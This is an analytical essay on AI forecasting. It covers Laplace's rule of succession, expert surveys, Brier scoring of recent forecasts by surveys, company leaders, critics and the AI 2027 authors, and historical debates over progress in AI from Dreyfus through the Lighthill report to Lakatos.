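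The forecasts whose dates had passed by 2012 all failed, but this was inevitable. Until AGI first arrives, every expired forecast is a miss, including one from an excellent forecaster who was five years too early. Fifteen misses out of fifteen would show that a weather forecaster is incompetent, but fifteen expired AGI forecasts mostly reflect the single fact that AGI had not arrived by 2012. They are still evidence against the reasoning behind them, such as the belief that a few more years of work on symbolic programs would be enough.

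The claim that today's forecasts are of the same kind as earlier ones is the hardest to judge. It is right in one important respect, since no forecaster has a track record on AGI itself, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. AI Impacts also found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits for human-level AI, which suggests that forecasters were not learning much from events. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who believes there is a 3% chance of a breakthrough every year will predict the same wait in 1990 as in 2010, and may be right to do so.

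Current forecasts also differ from earlier ones. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some forecasters now expect superintelligent AI as soon as next year. Many forecasters also use measurements. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate METR's time horizons and plan to revise their dates every quarter.

Earlier forecasters also relied on trends. Armstrong and Sotala describe predictions that AI would arrive when computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. These predictions assumed that AI needed only more "grind", meaning hard work and money, and no new insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind but very bad at predicting insight. A forecast based on time horizons makes a similar assumption if it treats progress on longer software tasks as a path to general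 ability. But it is a substantial improvement on the older forecasts because it starts from what AI systems can do rather than from the speed of chips.

Even if all three premises were true, they would justify doubting a predicted date but not being confident that it is wrong. Anyone who repeats the argument every year will be right until the year AGI arrives, and the argument can't be used to tell which year that will be. In 1996 a skeptic could have listed forty years of failed hopes for computer chess, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next spring. The direction of the errors may also have changed. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasts of the previous eighteen months had been too slow.

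### What seventy years of failure implies

Past failure is still evidence, and a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a way to measure how much. Suppose that every year has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and that before the first attempt every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* years without success, low values of *p* have become more plausible, because a high *p* would probably have produced a success by now. Averaging over all the values gives

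chance of success next year = 1/(*n* + 2).

AI began as a field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and the 70 years since have passed without human-level AI. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a first success after n failures at 1/(n + 2), which gives 1/72, or about 1.4%, for the next year.

For ten years, it is easiest to calculate the chance of continued failure. The chance of failing next year is 71/72. If that happens, there will have been 71 failures, so the chance of failing the year after is 72/73, and so on up to 80/81. When we multiply these ten fractions, nearly everything cancels:

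71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81.

The chance of success is about 12% (10/81) within ten years and reaches 50% only after 71 years, in 2097.

Under this rule, seventy years of failure still leave a 12% chance, or about one in eight, of AGI in the next decade, which is far from almost impossible. Each further year of failure lowers the chance for the following year, so the long record is no reason to think AGI must be due by now.

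The answer depends on some questionable assumptions:

- **The starting date.** Someone who thinks that serious attempts began with deep learning in 2012 would count 14 failures, and the chance for the next ten years would be 10/25, or 40%.
- **The starting odds.** With no failures at all, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year. Hardly anybody would have given the Dartmouth workshop even odds of AGI within twelve months. If we start with a 1/100 chance for the first year and adjust the formula to match, the chance for the next ten years falls to 10/179, or about 6%.
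- **Equal years.** The rule treats 1960, when a few people shared slow computers, as just as good an attempt as 2026. If we count research effort instead of years, and the next decade contains as much effort as the previous seventy years combined, the chance rises to about 50%.

The choice of unit matters much less. Counting in decades gives seven failures and a 1/9 chance for the next decade, close to 10/81.

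Laplace's rule also uses no information except the number of failures, so it is only a starting point. A chance of 10/81 means odds of 10 to 71. Suppose we then learn something that is ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. The odds become 100 to 71, and the chance rises from 12% to 58%, so it doesn't take extraordinary evidence to outweigh the seventy years of failures. People disagree about how strong the actual evidence is, and some of it, such as the agents' weakness at work that needs judgment, suggests that AGI is further off.

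At the start of 2026, for example, the Riemann hypothesis had gone about 166 years without a proof, so Laplace's rule gave it a 1/168 chance of being proved that year. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used it as an example of a problem that needs insight, and took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. That was sensible at the time, but by October 2026, anyone who had watched AI agents settle the Navier–Stokes problem had much better evidence than the hypothesis's age. Alpöge released his proof of the hypothesis in November.

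### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of comparable surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible. AI Impacts defines this as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 round and by 2047 in the 2023 round. The arrival of ChatGPT between the two rounds is the obvious explanation for this 13-year shift. But the 2023 round also had about four times as many participants, from six publication venues instead of two, so the change in who answered could also have contributed.

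The wording of the question made a much bigger difference. The survey asked other participants about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast in 2023 gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so the individual answers were not necessarily inconsistent. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests and puzzles, while "any occupation" makes them think of surgeons and priests. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2047" omits an equally legitimate answer from the same survey.

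The survey also asked about dates in two ways. Some participants estimated the probability that a milestone would be reached by a given year, and others named the year in which it would reach a given probability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* tried several methods of combining thousands of answers into one curve. It found that using the median of the answers had a high impact on the result, but had very low confidence that this was an improvement. The 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* is hard to fit into the series because it reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. However, a member of the 2019 team said in a discussion of the *2022 AI expert survey results* that people who had also answered in 2016 got their original question again.

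Surveyed experts have done reasonably well on narrower milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their median dates for achievements such as playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and found six too early and six too late, as expected of unbiased medians. But accuracy on narrow milestones is only modest evidence of accuracy on AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters, found that all had moved their dates closer in recent years, and judged none especially reliable. Forecasts also depend heavily on who answers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the people who chose to take part in the previous year's forecasting exercise had a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task.

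Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the newest large survey with dates for AGI, a round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. The experts forecast when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The forecast therefore includes both a definition of AGI and a way to decide whether it has been met, which most of the 95 predictions lacked. However, a footnote to the same article describes the milestone as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard.

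The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, people with excellent records on other kinds of questions, gave 2047. Including the 20% chance that the panel does not agree by 2100 lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% (0.8 × 50%), and that chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The panel answered several months before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so its next set of dates may be quite different.

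## How the forecasts of recent years have scored

Nobody will be able to grade most of those survey answers for decades. But since about 2021 people have made many forecasts of test scores, company revenue and new products a year or two ahead. Many of the deadlines have passed, and some forecasters gave probabilities, so others can work out how well they did.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a forecaster gave an event the probability *p*, the score is

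(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Low scores are good. Someone who gives every event 50% always scores 0.25, and someone who was certain of the wrong answer scores 1.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same ten events, and six of them happen. Ana gives every event a 60% chance. She scores 0.16 on each of the six that happen and 0.36 on each of the other four, for an average of 0.24. Ben gives five events a 90% chance, and all five happen. He gives the other five a 10% chance, and one of them happens. Nine of his forecasts score 0.01 and the tenth scores 0.81, for an average of 0.09.

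Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ana's is perfect, since she said 60% and 60% of the events happened. Ben's is slightly off, since his 90% events happened every time and his 10% events happened 20% of the time. He still gets a much better score, because he could tell which events were likely and Ana could not. Ten events are too few to be sure of this, though, since one more event going against his forecast would have raised his average score to 0.17.

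The Brier score also makes honesty the best policy. If Ana believes the chance of an event is *q* but announces *p*, she should expect a score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Her announcement can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A chief executive who privately gives AGI by 2028 a 30% chance but announces 90% should expect to score 0.36 worse than if he had announced 30%. He will only care about this if somebody scores his forecasts, and most public statements about AI don't include a probability to score.

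When the forecast is a number, such as a test score, forecasters can give a range they think has an 80% chance of containing the actual number. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of their ranges will contain it.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and they were not representative of any wider group. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected human-level AI by 2030.

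| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
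| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts on the whole, but some are less impressive than they look. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the near-perfect overall figure combines errors in opposite directions. On SWE-Bench Verified, o3 had already reached 71.7%. A forecast of no further progress after that would have missed by 9 points, while the median forecast missed by 7.

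The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI guessed at two causes from the explanations that a few dozen forecasters gave. Some mentioned how hard the test was and did not extend the trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. These forecasters were predicting what companies would disclose as well as what their models could do, and they were wrong about the disclosure.

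The record outside the benchmarks was mixed. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculated that a correct one would have brought a typical optimistic forecast to only about $19 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

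Brier scores can be calculated for three yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time. But three questions about one company's decisions prove very little.

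Calibration was better. Some participants gave 80% ranges, and across seven numerical questions about 77% of those ranges contained the outcome. The share was 87% for SWE-Bench Verified but only 58% for revenue. The overall figure is close to 80%, but it is limited evidence of good calibration because everyone was forecasting the same seven numbers. If revenue had come in at $18 billion, many more participants would have seemed well calibrated without knowing anything more.

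### Todd's scoring of eighteen months

Epoch AI's forecasters probably expected faster progress than almost any other group. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of people. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic. He suggested that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to eighteen.

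Todd's own forecasts were too low on some questions, although he was more bullish than most people. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. He forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. If the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published in September 2026, which Lean accepted, counts as such a solution, that forecast scores 0.86, close to the worst possible.

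He explains the errors quite convincingly. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also thought about benchmark scores the wrong way. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd mainly scored his own forecasts. He graded a March 2025 article in which he had described what would happen if the trend continued, and his answers to the panel questions. He added some other people's forecasts for comparison, including a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve such a mathematical problem in about 2054.

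This is a reasonable way to check one's own thinking but a weak sample of forecasts in general. A single change in the trend could make most of the benchmark forecasts miss together, so ten misses may be little more informative than two. Todd was also writing in October about forecasts for December. When a test score can only rise, a forecast can be proved too low as early as April but can't be proved too high until the year ends. Grading early therefore overstates the share of misses that were too low. For instance, Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may still turn out too high.

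But none of this fully accounts for a forecast of 32% when the result was already 94%. The panel's forecasts of time horizons also look too low. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

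Todd's conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He thinks that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. They underestimated how soon AI systems would reach their current abilities and revenue.

### Company leaders

Company leaders rarely give probabilities, so a grader has to rely on their wording. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". By any ordinary reading the forecast was wrong, since AI systems in December 2025 still failed at many things that most adults can do. But "smarter" has no agreed test, and someone defending the forecast could point out that these systems knew more languages than any person.

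On August 31, 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level "by the end of next year". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), called this the old prediction with the date quietly moved from 2025 to 2027. He has a point about the date, but the criterion has also changed. The new one is easier to meet because it excludes physical work, but harder because it requires superhuman ability at everything else. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each prediction, which would have required them to define "smarter", but got no reply.

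Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, which is clearly right for the world's code as a whole. But Amodei did not say whose code he meant. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the forecast was late rather than wrong for them, and Todd's rule of tripling the wait works fairly well.

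Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The ledger lists this forecast as missed too, but it is hard to grade.

Altman wrote only that AI agents might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025, so no outcome could have proved him wrong, and "materially" is vague. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year, so some companies evidently found agents useful.

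By August 2026, five of the predictions in the ledger had been settled and one had proved correct, an AI gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are rarely cautious, so this one-in-five rate may not be representative of forecasts in general.

Anthropic has also predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected this to be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027, but noted that a verdict could take longer if Anthropic kept its most powerful systems internal. Some of Anthropic's statements suggested a probability above 50% and others were less definite, so the prediction can't be given a Brier score, which requires a specific probability.

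### Critics

Critics' forecasts should be scored by the same standard. According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus was badly wrong to dismiss Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy". Marcus also set ten sample challenges for AI at the end of 2024, and on September 2, 2026 he said that "approximately zero" had been solved. He did not give a verdict on each one individually, and he wrote this six days before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result. One of his examples of what machines still can't do, writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, would need a jury to judge.

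The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been much more systematic. On January 1, 2018, he published a table of dated predictions and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic. Many of the predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction succeeds even if the event never happens, so a forecaster who is pessimistic enough can be right many times. But it fails if the event happens sooner, and in 2018 many readers expected Brooks's predictions to fail.

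Some of his grades are debatable. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would appear between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success. They were the next big thing, but they are deep learning systems, so a strict grader would not give him the point. He also predicted that a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns would be deployed in 2025. He graded that prediction more strictly, ruling that only half of it had come true.

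Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened sooner than he predicted but not in the form people had promised. He puts driverless taxis here, because people still help the cars remotely. The category could easily become an excuse, but in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* he made one of his predictions easier to prove wrong. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he now counts taxis with remote helpers. He then declared the prediction correct eighteen months early.

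Brooks's newer predictions are harder to check. For example, he predicts that language models able to explain which data led to their outputs will be "key to non annoying/dangerous/stupid deployments" over the next ten years. In 2036, he and a chatbot company could look at the same facts and disagree about whether he was right.

### Scenarios

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a scenario, or detailed story about the future, called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that a reader who missed the date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". The blog's author, Scott Alexander, was by then working with Kokotajlo on the sequel, so he was not a neutral judge. People remember this essay because it did well, and they have forgotten most of the others from 2021.

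The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, but a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario has ten independent details, each 80% likely to come true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had given the particular goals of the AIs in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

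In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of events with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. They concluded in February that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75% with more data. Results varied a lot between measures. The scenario had the best SWE-Bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

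The 65% depends on some choices. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Time horizons were at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the authors' model but at 66% of the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed all this and put their calculations in a public spreadsheet, so critics can calculate a different average. They also chose the lower figure as their headline, which suggests they weren't trying to make their results look better.

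The title *AI 2027* caused confusion. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but the most likely year can come well before the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next four years 10%, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls around 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers overstated the delay by comparing the old most likely year with new medians. The authors were partly responsible, since they admit they had not reported the old medians very prominently.

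### Revisions

The same post lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI had an even chance of arriving:

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts then started moving earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admitted that their old method had a huge weakness, because nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder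 would need.

In a big change on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the underlying figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined index, and since October 2025 they had gained about 29.

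Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%. If the estimate is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92. But METR presented AI's share of the speed-up as a guess, so the outcome is not settled in the way a test score is.

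The team then took the riskier step of keeping the model and discarding the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the superhuman researcher arrived around February 2027. This approach makes sense if the model was sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model was wrong, the few remaining simulations may be wrong too. The team could not reach a firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. Several simpler extrapolations, made without the model, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

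Forecasters who never change their forecasts are ignoring the news, but reasonable changes are hard to predict. If a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance today and thinks tomorrow's news is equally likely to raise that to 60% or lower it, the lower figure has to be 20%, so that the two average 40%. Otherwise the forecaster already expects to move in one direction and should do so now. Lifland's median moved earlier at every step from 2021 to April 2025, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly. Since then both men have moved their forecasts later and then earlier, as people responding to evidence might.

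Forecasters can avoid being proved wrong by replacing an old forecast with a new one, if nobody grades the old one. The AI Futures Project publishes its old dates and grades its scenario, while Marcus complains that Musk simply offers a new date. Even a careful forecaster can get too much credit, though. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, people will praise *AI 2027*, although its authors spent much of the year after publication expecting later dates. Forecasting tournaments deal with this by averaging a person's scores over the whole time a question is open. If an event happened, someone who had given it 30% for ten months and 80% for the last two would score 0.04 on the final forecast but 0.42 on average.

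### From benchmarks to AGI

Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores has so far been little guide to whose AGI forecasts are right. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well on the benchmark questions. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can make similar benchmark forecasts and still disagree about AGI. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differed greatly on when AGI would arrive partly because they disagreed about how much benchmark scores reveal, so the same score could be consistent with both their views.

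AI systems may soon make the benchmark forecasts themselves. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to unusual ones. Questions about AGI are especially unusual because forecasters have never seen a similar one resolved.

There is also no agreed rule for resolving these forecasts. A majority vote of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel would at least give an answer, but forecasters would then have to predict how the panelists will vote as well as how the technology will develop. The blogger titotal found that the Forecasting Research Institute had made an error with this kind of framing in an earlier question, and the institute corrected its report.

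The more basic problem with the November forecast is that it depends on a choice no company is likely to make. It counts a superhuman AI researcher as having arrived when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, but a company can have both. Lifland and colleagues could fix this before 2027 begins by naming an outside evaluator, such as METR, that has access to a leading company, and agreeing to accept the evaluator's verdict on December 31.

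## Criteria for scientific progress in AI

People who grade forecasts can check whether a test score reached 80% without asking whether researchers learned anything. A higher score may come from a discovery, a faster computer or more hours of work. AI researchers have argued about what counts as scientific progress since the 1960s, when Dreyfus said that their field was stagnating.

### The quarrel over stagnation

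In 1965 Dreyfus described a recurring pattern in AI, "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He found it in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many expected good translations to follow soon. But as Bar-Hillel observed, they had solved a large number of easy problems, and the few that remained were very hard. The General Problem Solver had a similar history. By 1959 it could solve the well-known puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. In December 1962 Newell listed the problems of organizing this program and others like it, and admitted that most were still at least partly unsolved.

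Papert asked in reply how anyone could measure progress, and how much of it would refute Dreyfus. He thought machines' performance was enough to show steady progress, but he considered it a crude measure. Dreyfus had pointed out that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block. According to Papert, the team had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to write and change. They cared about how many milliseconds their algorithms took to analyse a picture. The robot became ten times faster while Dreyfus's article was in press, and Papert said this had no significance either.

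Papert argued that specialized technical problems are a sign of maturity, as in aviation, where most researchers no longer build whole airplanes. An outsider who looks only at how intelligent the finished machines are will mistake this maturity for stagnation. For example, Greenblatt had designed his chess program to be easy for programmers to understand and modify, a quality nobody could see from its games.

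Papert was right that Dreyfus had no measure of progress and relied mostly on early work. But a field that takes a mistaken approach also produces specialized problems. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth spent centuries working out the right combinations of circles. Under Papert's argument, outsiders also can't judge progress by whether a robot is slow or fast, so they have to take the researchers' word that the field is maturing.

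### Performance, explanation, prediction and new problems

The best argument for judging AI by performance is that people can check whether a machine has achieved something no machine could do before without agreeing on a theory. The main difficulty is that the performance may reveal little about the idea the researchers wanted to test. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems, used rules of thumb that they thought resembled human reasoning. Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in less than five minutes without such rules. Wang's program was clearly better at proving theorems, but it didn't help explain how people prove them.

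In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, about a British report on the field, John McCarthy complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes a paper saying so, often with no coherent account of how the program works. One newsletter, for example, printed the results of computer chess tournaments as if nobody could examine how the programs worked. McCarthy wanted to know why a program had missed the right move and in what other positions it would make the same mistake. Such explanations help people build the next program. But an explanation can be satisfying and still be false, and a network with billions of connections may have no short explanation.

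A successful prediction, especially a surprising one, is good protection against explanations that researchers invent afterwards. But people can predict things they don't understand. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from old records without knowing what caused them.

Research can also make progress by revealing problems that nobody knew existed. When researchers first connected cameras to computers, they discovered how messy pictures of the real world are and how much work people do, without noticing, to interpret them. It is hard to tell a deep problem from one that the researchers' own approach created. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the problem of how a program that reasons by logic can work out everything an action leaves unchanged. For example, when a robot moves a block, the program needs some way to infer that the walls stay the same color.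 Some philosophers think the frame problem reveals something important about intelligence, while others think it mostly shows the limits of logic as a way to program robots.

### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, approached James Lighthill about an independent review of AI. Lighthill was a famous applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in the field. He charged the council for 39 days' work (Agar, *What is science for?*, 2020). The council published his survey with comments by four other scientists.

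In *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people at specific tasks, such as translating or assembling products.
- **B, building robots:** machines that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, including chess programs. Lighthill called this work a "bridge" between the other two categories.
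- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system:** models of the brain and of human psychology.

Lighthill judged AI by what its researchers had promised, and concluded that no part of the field had had the major impact they predicted. He found some respectable work on automation and on the nervous system, but very little to justify building robots. He also compared AI's work on advanced automation with what engineers had achieved by conventional methods in the same years. AI had nothing comparable to the automatic landing system that a British company had built for aircraft, which the company had convinced regulators would fail less than once in ten million landings.

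Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Programs therefore succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge about the problem. He admired Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that could discuss a tabletop of imaginary blocks in English. But it needed a large computer and was slow even on this narrow subject, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending it much.

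Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for *basic* research, which had its own aim of finding the general principles of intelligent behavior. He also said that the failure of some wild forecasts was irrelevant to the merit of the work. He was right, because the value of a discovery doesn't depend on what someone promised beforehand. But the forecasts were evidence about the researchers' judgment, which the council also had to consider. Such forecasts had also continued, and in 1972 Lighthill received letters from respected scientists who thought that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

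The other replies used different criteria. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh valued AI mainly for its contribution to psychology, because the defects of a theory written as a program show up as soon as someone runs it. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh research group, wanted the council to judge AI researchers by whether they advanced computer programming. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill and thought that AI's defenders credited it with programming techniques that others had invented. McCarthy objected to the comparison with aircraft. He wrote that the landing system worked because airports provide radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would require AI.

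Lighthill's report led to a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major program came in September 1982. Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it appeared. He also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. That belief would have made him unlikely to be impressed by a computer program that stacked simulated blocks.

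Lighthill also made forecasts for the next 25 years. He correctly predicted that nobody would build a highly general learning system in the twentieth century. But he also thought reading handwriting was "completely out of reach", and banks were using neural networks to read checks in the 1990s. He predicted that work in category B would lose prestige and then funding. This soon happened in Britain, but it is weak evidence of his foresight because he was advising the people who controlled the funding.

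### Lakatos and symbolic AI

Comparing results with promises assesses progress at a single moment. Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging science over a longer period, by evaluating research programmes. A research programme is a series of theories that share a core assumption. When an experimental result contradicts the current theory, researchers keep the core assumption and change a less central one.

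Lakatos thought it was often reasonable to keep a theory when observations contradicted it. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. They kept the theory and suggested that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 they found Neptune very close to where the calculations had placed it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if the changes made to protect its theory predict new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if the changes only explain away known failures, as they would have if the astronomers had found nothing and declared the planet invisible.

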